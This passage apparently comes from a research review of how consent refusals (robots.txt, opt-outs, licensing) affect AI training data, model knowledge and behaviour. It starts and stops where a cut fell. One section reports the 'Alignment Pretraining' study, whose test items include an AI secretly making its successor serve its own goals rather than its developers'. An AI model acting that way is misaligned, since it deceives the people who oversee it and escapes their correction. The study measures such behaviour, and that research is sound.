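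Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) varied the robots.txt rules on 36 websites in a controlled experiment over 40 days. On average, bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues describe the compliance they found among AI bots as moderate. Some apparent violations came from visitors using another bot's name, so a developer can be blamed for a visit its bot never made.

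Compliance is much worse among bots that fetch a page because a user has asked a question. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* tested 23 crawlers that served third-party AI assistants. Only one fetched and respected robots.txt, and 20 never requested it. According to the trade site PPC Land, OpenAI states in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person started the visit. Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, while Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file.

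Figures from TollBit, which sells publishers tools for managing AI bots, don't entirely match Anthropic's statement. According to Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*, Claude-User reached pages that robots.txt disallowed on 9% of sites in Europe and 26% in North America in the first half of 2026. ChatGPT-User did so on about half of the European sites that named it. These figures are weak evidence against any one company, because TollBit profits when publishers worry about bots and some of the visits could have come from other bots posing as these two.

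These bots can affect training too. A page that ChatGPT-User fetches may become part of a user's chat, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a company training on chats could train on that page even if the site had refused GPTBot. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on AI shopping agents, cites network data showing that user-triggered crawling grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

### Photographers who stopped uploading

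Audits count refusals that apply to existing material. People can also refuse by no longer producing material or by putting it elsewhere. A release of photographs by Unsplash, a free stock photo site, gave economists a way to measure this.

Unsplash lets anyone use its contributors' pictures for almost any purpose. In August 2020, it released a dataset of 25,000 nature photographs for commercial use, including AI training. Contributors got no payment and couldn't opt out, although they could delete their pictures or their accounts. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) followed 8,298 contributors with at least one picture in the dataset and compared them with 3,754 others who had pictures that met the selection criteria but weren't among the 25,000.

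Before the release, the affected contributors uploaded an average of 2.9 pictures a month. Afterwards, their uploads fell by about 1.1 a month, or 38%, relative to the comparison group. By May 2023, about 4.5% of them had left, compared with 3.8% of the others, a difference that is only just statistically detectable.

The pattern of the cuts suggests that AI was part of the reason. Contributors with several pictures in the dataset cut their uploads by 45%, and those with just one by 22%. People who used professional equipment or advertised themselves for hire cut back more than amateurs did. Overall, uploads fell by 34% up to August 2022, when a capable image generator became freely available, and by 49% afterwards.

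The affected photographers didn't post less on Instagram, so they apparently hadn't given up photography. They were also three times as likely as the comparison group to join Unsplash's later paid programme, whose licence prohibits AI training.

The 38% may still be too high. The affected group had been uploading about three times as many pictures as the comparison group, partly because people with many eligible pictures were more likely to have one chosen. If everyone's uploads had fallen by the same percentage, the busier group would have lost more pictures per month, and the difference would have appeared as an effect of the release. Peukert and colleagues report broadly similar results from a statistical model that is less prone to this problem, but they say its estimates are sensitive to the heaviest uploaders.

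The new pictures also became less varied. Uploads from the affected group had about 28% more close matches in the site's older stock than expected. Individual photographers had hardly changed what they shot, so the loss of variety came from a change in who kept uploading. This resembles consent bias, except that the missing pictures never reached the site and weighting cannot restore them.

Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the whole catalogue for commercial AI use would have cut the growth in pictures per contributor by 39%. The estimate assumes all contributors would react as the affected group did. A developer that trains without asking gets more data at first but may have less new material to collect later.

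### What payment might change

Payment is an obvious way to keep contributors, and Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) model how it might affect their sales in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*. Their economic model has one platform and two creators, one of whom makes better pictures. Customers, whose tastes differ, can buy from either creator or pay for an AI picture that suits them exactly. The AI depends on training data from both creators.

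If creators are not paid for training data, they earn money only from sales. A creator who sells too little will leave and take her data with her. The platform therefore keeps the price of human-made pictures low enough for the weaker creator to sell just enough to stay.

If the platform has to share its AI income equally between the creators who contribute data, and let them opt out, the weaker creator can cover her costs from that payment. The platform then no longer needs to protect her sales, so it raises the price of human-made pictures and moves customers to the AI. The table applies the paper's formulas to 1,000 customers, with invented values for the quality of the pictures, the creators' costs and the share of income they receive.

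| | Training data unpaid | Training data paid |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human-made picture | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Price of an AI picture | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 200 | 0 |
| Better creator's sales | 300 | 25 |
| AI pictures sold | 500 | 975 |
| Weaker creator's income | 30 | 134 |
| Better creator's income | 45 | 141 |

Both creators earn much more, although one sells nothing and the other almost nothing. The AI is no better or cheaper than before. Customers lose, because the platform charges them all that an AI picture is worth to them and the cheaper alternative is gone. In this example the platform's income also falls, from 350 to 275, so it would pay only if a law required it. Across everyone in the model, the gains from payment still exceed the losses.

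This result assumes that the AI earns nothing without the creators' data and that creators who leave take their data with them. The second assumption fits a licence that needs renewing, but not a company that has already scraped the pictures and trained on them. Such a company has little reason to protect anyone's sales. The result can also change if the platform pays according to the quality of each creator's work, because a displaced creator whose data adds little might then earn too little to stay.

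Together, the model and the Unsplash study suggest that paying contributors could maintain the supply of training data without preserving the market for their work. In the model, a right to opt out wouldn't help the weaker creator keep her customers, because using it would lose her the AI income and gain her no sales.

### What audits cannot show

A robots.txt file records what a site owner asked for. An auditor would need to know what is in the training corpus to find out whether a developer complied, and most leading developers keep that secret. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues therefore make no claim about the content of any model's training data.

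A developer whose crawler breaks no rules can still use text from sites that refuse crawling. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, refused Common Crawl access to those same pages. Anyone who downloads the dataset today still gets that text.

Server logs have the opposite weakness, since they can show that a bot opened a forbidden page but not why. The bot may have been answering one person's question rather than collecting training data. If the carers' forum banned GPTBot in 2024 and its logs show no visits since, its owner can be fairly confident that the ban works. But the sister can't learn from the logs whether a developer already had her post from an older crawl or from a copy on somebody's blog.

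## Training experiments on knowledge and skill

Measuring how refusals affect a model requires training experiments, because an audit only measures how much text they remove from a corpus. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models with and without text from sites that block AI crawlers, then gave them the same tests. They call the difference in performance the data compliance gap. For example, if a model trained on all the text answers 60% of a test correctly and a model trained without the refused text answers 57%, the gap is three percentage points.

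The gap depends on the subject tested, the size of the model and the length of training, so it can be near zero on general knowledge but large on medicine.

### Two ways to measure the gap

Fan and colleagues filtered FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, using each site's robots.txt as of January 2025. They removed documents from sites that blocked the crawlers of 11 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl, even if the site had allowed crawling when Common Crawl collected the page. The filter removed 8% of the tokens, mostly from news, science and technology, and health sites. The mix of topics hardly changed, though the share of personal blogs rose slightly.

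The exact way to measure the gap is to train one model from scratch on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, with everything else the same. This is expensive because every version of the corpus needs its own complete training run.

Researchers can use less computation by training a single model on filtered text almost to the end, then copying it and finishing each copy on different text. In this last stretch, called the cooldown, the training program makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights. One copy is trained only on more filtered text, while the others are also trained on refused text from news, medical, or maths and science sites. In their largest experiment, Fan and colleagues trained the shared model on 1.6 trillion tokens and each of four copies on another 100 billion. This took 2 trillion tokens in total, compared with 6.8 trillion for four separate models.

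The cheaper method is only an approximation, because text may affect a model differently if it appears only at the end of training. But it also shows developers how much they would gain by licensing refused text late in training.

### Average scores with and without refused sites

For the exact measurement, Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. They also trained a third model to see what would happen if the whole news industry refused. For that model, they removed 1,158 news publishers from the filtered corpus, which reduced its tokens by about another 4%.

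| Test | All text | Refused sites removed | News publishers also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| Average without WinoGrande | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

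The average scores are almost the same. Removing the news publishers also didn't make the model worse at answering questions about political claims or about facts that change over time, where newspapers might seem most useful.

The filtered model did worse on two kinds of factual question in a separate benchmark called Pinocchio: facts that Wikipedia presents in tables, lists or databases, and claims altered to mislead a model. Many science, medical and news sites block crawlers. Fan and colleagues suggest that science and medical sites contain many structured facts, and that newspaper articles help a model to resist false claims.

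### How much of the difference is noise

WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which of two things a word refers to, so guessing scores about 50%. The model trained without refused sites scored 5.3 points higher than the model trained on everything. This is the odd result in the table, because it is hard to see why removing health and news pages would make a model better at interpreting pronouns. The filtered model's average score is 0.3 points higher than the other model's with WinoGrande included and 0.3 points lower without it.

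Two models trained on exactly the same text can get different scores, because training starts from random weights and presents the documents in a random order. To measure this variation, *Signal and Noise* (2025) trained ten models of about a billion weights each, varying only the starting weights and the order of the text. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) gives a practical rule that one corpus counts as better than another only if its advantage is larger than this random variation. Fan and colleagues trained one model per corpus, so they could not apply the rule to their own results.

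*Signal and Noise* also found that HellaSwag scores are steady but barely differ between models. ARC-Challenge distinguishes models better, but its scores fluctuate more. The results here fit that pattern, since all three models scored 42.0 on HellaSwag and the model trained on the least text scored highest on ARC-Challenge.

Some of the tests were also too hard for models this small. On CommonsenseQA, which has five answers per question, all three models scored between 20% and 21%, about the same as guessing. Such a test can't reveal a loss of knowledge, because even the model trained on everything hasn't learned enough to score well above chance. The experiment therefore rules out a large gap in general knowledge for small models, but a small gap remains possible.

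### Republished text and the limits of the filter

Fan and colleagues think the gap is small partly because material from sites that block crawlers also appears on other sites. They searched both corpora for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word fragments with pages from the New York Times website. These documents made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the filtered one. Many of the matches left after filtering were articles that a blog or another news site had republished. Some sites that block crawlers are themselves republishers, such as Medical Xpress, which carries press releases that also appear elsewhere.

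This explanation also makes the result less encouraging. If the model learned what the New York Times reported from copies in its training data, the filter preserved that knowledge partly by failing to enforce the newspaper's refusal. A filter that also removed copies might produce a larger gap. Fan and colleagues did not train a model on data filtered this way, and they consider rules based on web addresses the most practical option available.

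The result also applies only to robots.txt. The audit by Longpre and colleagues found that restrictive terms of service cover far more text, so the loss of 8% of the tokens does not show what would happen if developers honoured those terms too.

### Medical text and newspaper articles

With the method that needs less compute, the clearest gap was in medicine. During the cooldown, Fan and colleagues restored the text of nine medical sites that had refused consent, including WebMD, Healthline and the publisher BioMed Central. They measured the effect with PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, and with public health and science questions from Pinocchio.

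| Text used in the cooldown | PubMedQA | Pinocchio health and science |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered text only | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| Filtered text and refused news | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| Filtered text and refused maths and science | 61.6 | 45.6 |
| Filtered text and refused medical text | 63.0 | 46.9 |

These scores come from the models trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. Adding medical text raised the PubMedQA score by 1.6 points, while the other additions changed it by only 0.2. Medical text also raised the score on the Pinocchio questions by 2.4 points, but maths and science text raised it by 1.1, so about a point of the medical gain may be noise. The PubMedQA scores all differ by multiples of 0.2, which fits a test of 500 questions, so the 1.6-point gain would be eight more correct answers.

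In the shorter experiment, with 100 billion tokens in total, adding the medical text did not improve the PubMedQA score, which fell slightly from 57.4 to 57.0, possibly because the model had seen too little of the restored text. The nine sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, and Fan and colleagues added them in proportion to their natural share of a 4.5-trillion-token corpus. At that share, that text would have made up only about 0.2% of the cooldown, or roughly 20 million tokens in the short run and 200 million in the long one. If so little text produces a real gain, the pages must be unusually useful, but one run with eight more correct answers is weak evidence for that.

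Filtering also made the models slightly less likely to reproduce newspaper articles. Fan and colleagues gave each model the first 256 tokens of 12,800 New York Times articles and compared its continuations with the originals. On average, the longest matching stretch was about 8% shorter for the model trained without refused sites. That model also scored lower on factual questions written from the articles (27.5% versus 28.9%). Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions, so the loss of knowledge is uncertain. Models of this size copy little to begin with, which limits what the test can show about copying by larger models.

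### Training only on openly licensed text

Removing refused text follows an opt-out rule, whereas training only on openly licensed text comes closer to opt-in.

The choice matters because most owners have not stated their wishes in a form that a filter can read. When Xu and colleagues prepared image data for Apertus 1.5, their usual exclusion rule removed about 2% of MINT-1T, a large open collection of images and text. Keeping only sites in their database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%.

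Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built *The Common Pile v0.1*, an eight-terabyte collection of text that is either in the public domain or openly licensed. They define an open licence as one that lets anyone access, use, change and share a work for any purpose, which excludes licences that forbid commercial use. The 30 sources include research papers, patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates, old books, wikis and computer code.

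People often repost someone else's work under a licence they had no right to give, a practice called licence laundering. Kandpal and colleagues therefore left out several existing collections whose licence labels they didn't trust. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, since a notice may cover only one photograph on a page. They also excluded text written by AI models trained on unlicensed work.

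An open licence is weaker than consent to AI training. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that an author who chose one may never have thought about language models. The licence also covers only copyright, not the claims of people the text describes.

To test the quality of the text, Kandpal and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from different corpora. Models trained on the Comma dataset, their filtered and rebalanced version of the Common Pile, scored higher on every test than models trained on three earlier collections of openly licensed text. One of these, Common Corpus, is multilingual and has about 2 trillion tokens. It contains much less English, and it doesn't keep a licence record for every document.

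Models trained on the Comma dataset also beat those trained on FineWeb, a leading collection of ordinary web text, on tests of academic and scientific knowledge. They did clearly worse on three tests of everyday reasoning, including HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues point to research that links HellaSwag scores to text from personal blogs and tutorials and about hobbies and sport, which their sources barely cover. The Common Pile's conversations come mainly from technical question-and-answer sites, software projects and chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system. Most online conversations between ordinary people don't carry an open licence.

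They then trained two larger models, each with 7 billion weights. Comma v0.1-1T learned from a trillion tokens and beat older models of the same size and training length, including the first Llama, on more than half the tests. It was especially good at writing code and weaker on everyday reasoning.

Comma v0.1-2T was trained on twice as many tokens and performed about as well as Llama 2 and other models with similar budgets. Kandpal and colleagues didn't have 2 trillion tokens of new text, so they repeated the same mixture, using some sources as many as 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored higher on most tests. Much of that lead may come from the longer training, but a developer restricted to open licences would struggle to find enough text to train for as long.

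### Nine corpora under one recipe

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, compared openly licensed corpora with others over longer training. They used one recipe to train models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion weights, on nine corpora. Six of the corpora had mixed or unstated licences. The other three, which they class as permissively licensed, were the English part of Common Corpus, the Comma dataset and MixtureVitae, a newer corpus. The table gives the results for the largest models after 300 billion tokens, with FineWeb-Edu as the comparison.

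| Corpus | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 57 | 26 | 21 | 64 |
| MixtureVitae | 56 | 39 | 49 | 59 |
| Comma dataset | 50 | 27 | 21 | 56 |
| Common Corpus (English) | 47 | 25 | 19 | 53 |

Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that licence status alone doesn't predict performance. MixtureVitae's overall score supports this, since it is within a point of FineWeb-Edu's, while the two other permissive corpora trail by 7 and 10 points. But MixtureVitae closes the gap only because of its scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and it trails by five points on the other tests. Unlike the other two permissive corpora, it contains a lot of instruction, reasoning and AI-generated text, which resembles those two tests.

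MixtureVitae is also less strict about permission. It adds material that its creators consider low-risk to its permissively licensed text, while Kandpal and colleagues excluded AI-generated text because its legal status is unsettled. MixtureVitae's high score therefore shows that developers can do well without a conventional web crawl, but not that they can do well using only text whose authors all gave permission.

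Comma, a dataset of openly licensed text, looks weaker here than in its creators' own experiment. They reported that training on Comma gave better results on school science questions than training on FineWeb. Nezhurina and colleagues found that training on Comma gave a score of 36% on the harder set of these questions, compared with 48% for FineWeb-Edu. The choice of comparison dataset probably explains much of the difference, because FineWeb-Edu keeps only web pages that a classifier rates as educational.

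### Apertus at full scale

The Apertus models show that a developer can train at a much larger scale while respecting opt-outs. After applying the retroactive filter described earlier, Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained one model with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion, each on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English.

| Model before post-training | General language understanding | Factual knowledge | MMLU |
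|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 |

The smaller Apertus model performed about as well as competing models, and its factual average, which includes several tests of regional and cultural knowledge, was higher than Llama's. The larger model matched Llama on general language, but its factual average was almost 8 points below Llama's and nearly 14 points below Qwen's.

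The 70B Apertus model has almost nine times as many weights as the smaller one but scored only two points higher on factual knowledge, compared with a gain of more than 13 points for Llama. The smaller model had the same filter and did well, which suggests that the problem was in how the team trained the larger model rather than in the missing text. Xu and colleagues later found that the 70B model learned better when they doubled the maximum size of the adjustments to its weights, and concluded that the original setting had probably been too low.

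Apertus differs from Llama and Qwen in other ways too. Its team used a training method that hides some tokens from the learning process to prevent memorisation, and chose its own mix of languages. Meta and Alibaba don't publish the training data for Llama and Qwen, so outsiders can't tell how much refused text they used. The Apertus team did not train an unfiltered version for comparison. Its results show that a model can respect robots.txt and remain competitive with some models of its time, but they can't be used to measure the data compliance gap.

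Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, kept the retroactive filter and scored better than its predecessor on nearly every test. Better data selection, longer training and new post-training methods all contributed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of refusals either.

### Small languages

Models for a language with few writers online depend more on each publisher's text. The National Library of Norway measured this dependence when the government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the library and two universities trained 17 models, each with 7 billion weights, with the rightsholders' consent.

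The basic corpus contained 40 billion words and left out books and newspapers controlled by publishers. The extended corpus contained 82 billion words, about 26 billion of them from those publishers. The publishers' text therefore made up nearly a third of the extended corpus, a much larger share than refusals removed from FineWeb-Edu.

Adding both books and newspapers to the training data tended to improve performance across 28 Norwegian tasks, such as translation, summarising and answering questions. Adding fiction seemed to make performance worse, but hardly any of the tasks tested storytelling, so novels may still be useful for training.

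The comparison may overstate the publishers' contribution, because some of the benefit could have come from the larger variety of text in general. The researchers also added more foreign text to the extended corpus to keep the same balance of languages. All the models received the same amount of training, so those trained on the basic corpus read it about three times, while those trained on the extended corpus read it about twice. The researchers tested publishers' material more directly by further training nine copies of the basic-corpus model on different groups of books and newspapers.

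Openly licensed text can't easily replace text from current publishers. In *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) assembled 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German, the largest such collection to date. They started with the German part of Common Corpus and cut it from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion by applying stricter rules on licences and quality. Historical newspapers make up about 47% of the finished corpus, a single collection of public-domain literature another 32%, and scientific text about half a percent. A model trained only on this corpus would learn a lot of German but little about modern medicine, and it could also absorb the prejudices in old newspapers.

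Developers of models for smaller languages may still choose strict rules. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), which describes a model for Polish and other European languages, reports excluding any source whose rights are reserved in robots.txt, page tags or terms of service. If a rights holder objects later, the developers remove the text from the data for future versions. They do not compare the model with a version trained on the excluded sources, so the policy's effect on performance is unknown.

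### Rare subjects and frontier models

An average score can hide a large loss in a narrow subject. Suppose a general test has 10,000 questions, of which 20 concern caring for someone who takes lithium. A model trained on all sites answers 15 of the 20 correctly, and a model trained without the sites that refused consent answers 5. If they do equally well on the other questions, the filtered model's overall score is only 0.1 percentage points lower. Researchers would be unable to distinguish that gap from random differences between models, but a carer who relied on the answers would notice the loss. Researchers would need separate tests for such subjects, with enough questions to detect a change.

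The evidence doesn't show whether the gap grows or shrinks in frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. Fan and colleagues point out that larger models memorise more, so losing a detailed source could harm their performance more. The gain from medical text on PubMedQA appeared only after the longer training. Nezhurina and colleagues also found that differences between most corpora widened as models grew.

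Other results suggest the opposite. Fan and colleagues found a smaller gap on the Pinocchio tests as a whole after 1.7 trillion tokens than after 100 billion. A large model trained on more text may also learn a fact from many scattered mentions, without the original article. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, correctly answered 91.7% of the questions written from New York Times articles without being shown the articles. It may have learned those facts from other sources, or the articles may have been in its training data.

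Experiments with small models can rank corpora in the wrong order. MixtureVitae ranked near the bottom for the smallest models Nezhurina and colleagues trained, but came close to FineWeb-Edu for the largest. A developer who tested it only at the smallest size would probably have rejected it.

The comparison by Fan and colleagues uses refusals from January 2025, and its largest models have 1.5 billion weights. No larger repeat seems to have appeared by late 2026. A convincing repeat would involve training several pairs of larger models with current refusals and testing them on medicine and smaller languages as well as general knowledge. Frontier developers have the computing power to do this and could also measure how much of the loss they recover by licensing text.

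## Training experiments on behaviour and values

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the values, honesty, bias or safety of models trained with and without refused text. Researchers could make this comparison by training pairs of models, as Fan and colleagues did. A model trained without refused text could do as well on every test of knowledge as one trained with it and still treat people differently.

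A few projects have come close to testing how consent rules affect model behaviour. Fan and colleagues mainly tested knowledge, though their filtered model was also worse at handling claims altered to mislead it. Xu and colleagues used a published charter to guide the post-training of Apertus 1.5 and tested its safety, but they had no unfiltered model to compare it with. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti left the effect of refusals of consent on models' fairness, accuracy and political neutrality to future research.

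The remaining evidence is indirect. Researchers have varied the subject, source and toxicity of training text and measured how the resulting models behaved. These experiments can show whether the mix of text affects behaviour, but they did not filter text by consent.

### Adding and removing text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether a model trained on a lot of text about misaligned AI behaves worse when someone tells it that it is an AI assistant. Misaligned AI acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or seeking power.

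They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each. Each model learned from about 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion in midtraining, a late stage that uses longer and better documents. Only the text about AI differed:

- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, the researchers used lists of terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other non-human minds. This took out 9.3% of the pretraining text, and they filled the gap by repeating some of the rest.
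- For the third model, they added documents in which an AI behaves badly. These made up about 1% of the tokens.
- For the fourth, they added the same amount of text in which an AI faces a similar choice and behaves well.

AI models wrote all the added documents, in forms that ranged from news articles to science fiction.

The test has 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers a good action and a tempting bad one. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it serve the model's own goals. The misalignment rate is the percentage of questions on which the model chooses the bad action. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions mostly on articles, and the added documents covered the same situations as these questions. They based the other 1,503 on textbooks and added no matching documents.

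All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last column of the table gives the rates when the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest.

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
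| Filtered | 31% | 22% | Well above 9% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | Between 9% and 34% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a weak preference for the good actions. Filtering strengthened that preference, and adding good examples strengthened it far more, even on questions that the added documents didn't cover. Bad examples had little effect, raising the rate by six points on the questions they matched and not at all on the others.

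The researchers trained each model only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. They repeated every question in eight formats, but that doesn't measure random variation between training runs. Such variation could explain a gap of six points but is unlikely to explain one of 36.

### Why good examples did more than filtering

*Alignment Pretraining* offers the explanation that the filtered model had few bad examples to imitate but no good ones either, because it had seen almost no text about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The good examples often show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it.

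The comparison also gave the good examples an advantage, because the researchers added about 2,800 of them for each article question, while the filter removed neutral and favourable text about AI along with the bad. The experiment therefore shows that thousands of targeted examples can have more effect than an imprecise filter, but not that one good example outweighs one bad one.

In the experiment, adding about 1% of text cut the misalignment rate by 36 percentage points. If the same holds for examples written by people, such as the kind reply to the sister on the carers' forum, their writers' refusal to consent could do more harm than the amount of text removed suggests. Such replies might make up 1% of a corpus or less.

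This step is an inference, because the researchers selected text by subject rather than by consent, and added good examples rather than removing them. The examples were also about AI systems, and nobody has tested whether a model learns kindness from a forum in the same way.

The same reasoning suggests that some refusals of consent could improve a model's behaviour. Novelists and newspapers have written many of the stories about dangerous machines. If they refuse, the corpus becomes slightly more like the filtered one, which produced the better-behaved model.

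Developers may also be able to replace the data they lose. AI models wrote the good examples in the experiment, so no author had to agree to their use. The examples also worked when the researchers added them late. A model given them only in the last 1% of its training had a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% for one given them throughout. Adding the examples lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four points. Substitutes for the forum reply would be harder to judge, since an AI model that writes them has itself learned how carers talk from text that carers wrote.

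### Political content in training data

Refusals of consent could also shift a model's political views, if those views come from its training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared models' political views with the data they were trained on. The researchers sampled about 1.4 million English documents from six datasets used to train three families of open models, and used AI models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

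Most documents were neutral. About 5% of those in the pretraining and midtraining datasets leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. The post-training datasets contained less political text but were more lopsided, with left-to-right ratios of about 4.5 in the preference data and 6.29 in the example conversations. The real imbalance may be larger, because in a check on news articles the labelling method correctly identified 59% of left-leaning articles and 75% of right-leaning ones.

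Ceron and colleagues then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting advice websites. They grouped the answers into eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, and compared each model's position on each issue with the position of its training documents. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

This is weak evidence that the documents caused the views. Each correlation rests on only eight issues. The pretraining datasets also correlate more strongly with one another (0.96 on average) than the models do with their own data. A model's views would therefore probably match a dataset it was not trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association. To show causation, they would have had to change the political mix of the data and retrain the model.

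OLMo 3, the only model with public data for every training stage, already showed the same leaning before post-training, so post-training can't be the only source of it.

Real refusals would change the political mix, though the direction is uncertain. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58% of politically neutral news outlets ban GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus has 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. If every political document came from such outlets and the developer removed those that refuse, the ratio would become

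1.77 × 0.804 / 0.959 ≈ 1.48

The corpus would still lean left, but less so, and it would lose over half of its neutral reporting. However, much political text comes from other kinds of site. On the audience-based measure, refusal rates were also similar on the left and right, so the left-to-right ratio would stay almost unchanged. The loss of middle-ground text appears on both measures, so it is the safer prediction.

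### Old books and old attitudes

A developer can avoid refusals of consent altogether by training on books and newspapers whose copyright has expired, but their authors wrote for readers whose views about race, women, religion and disability differed from today's.

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) examined 13 public-domain collections in nine languages from Common Corpus, whose texts date mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. They first tried an existing toxicity classifier, a program that scores how offensive a text is. It was trained on modern web text and did badly on the old material, giving high scores to passages with many capital letters and to harmless uses of words such as "fear" and "army". Scanning errors in old newspapers also make classifiers less accurate.

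These examples are all false alarms, which would waste scarce text. Filters probably often miss harmful text too. A filter trained on angry website comments could easily let through a calm Victorian essay that ranks the races, because the essay looks nothing like those comments.

Arnett and colleagues therefore built a new classifier. They had the AI model Llama 3.1 score two million passages from 0 to 3 for violence and for prejudice about origin, sex, religion and disability, with instructions to look for biased beliefs as well as open hatred. They then trained the classifier, a smaller program, on part of the results. Violence was the most common problem. In each other category, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above zero. These rates depend heavily on the accuracy of Llama's scores, which the researchers checked against only 15 passages labelled by people.

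Because old text is scarce, the researchers recommend keeping most of what the classifier flags. An AI model would add a content warning to mildly toxic passages and rewrite the worst ones. They didn't train a language model on the resulting text, so the study shows that old attitudes enter the corpus but not how much they affect a model's answers.

### Experiments on toxic text

By 2023, many developers filtered toxic text out of their training data, but few had published evidence of how this affected their models. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of this filtering and other common data choices by training 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each.

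Models trained on text filtered for toxicity produced less toxic text, but they were also worse at recognising it, which matters for a model that moderates a forum. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of the corpus and lowered scores on question-answering tests by an average of 2.7%. Some of that loss may have come from training on less text. A filter for writing quality improved most test scores but increased toxic output.

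Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile, which is closer to what happens when a publisher refuses consent. Removing books (about 7% of the corpus) lowered a combined measure of toxic output by 6.2%, while removing Wikipedia (2%) raised it by 4.2%. Both sources contain well-edited writing, but books also include a lot of profane and sexual text. The amount of text withheld and the publisher's reputation may therefore be poor predictors of how a refusal affects model behaviour.

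The study lacked a control in which the researchers removed the same amount of text at random. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) included one in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. They trained very small models on about 100 million words and tested whether a model preferred sentences with stereotypes to sentences that contradicted them. About 3.4% of the sentences in their corpus were toxic or hateful.

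Removing the toxic sentences clearly reduced the models' bias and slightly reduced their language ability. When the researchers instead removed an equal number of harmless sentences, ability fell by the same amount but bias fell less, so the content of the removed text mattered as well as the amount. They also had an AI model rewrite the toxic sentences, much as Arnett and colleagues propose for old books. Rewriting reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because it introduced the AI model's own biases.

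Trhlik and colleagues did not give these models the post-training that a chatbot receives. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did include post-training in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, and their results supported the opposite recommendation about toxic text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to a fixed amount of clean web text. The resulting mixtures contained from 0% to 25% 4chan text, and they trained two models with about a billion weights on each one. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests, which prompts models with text about minority groups.

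| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After training on example conversations | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |

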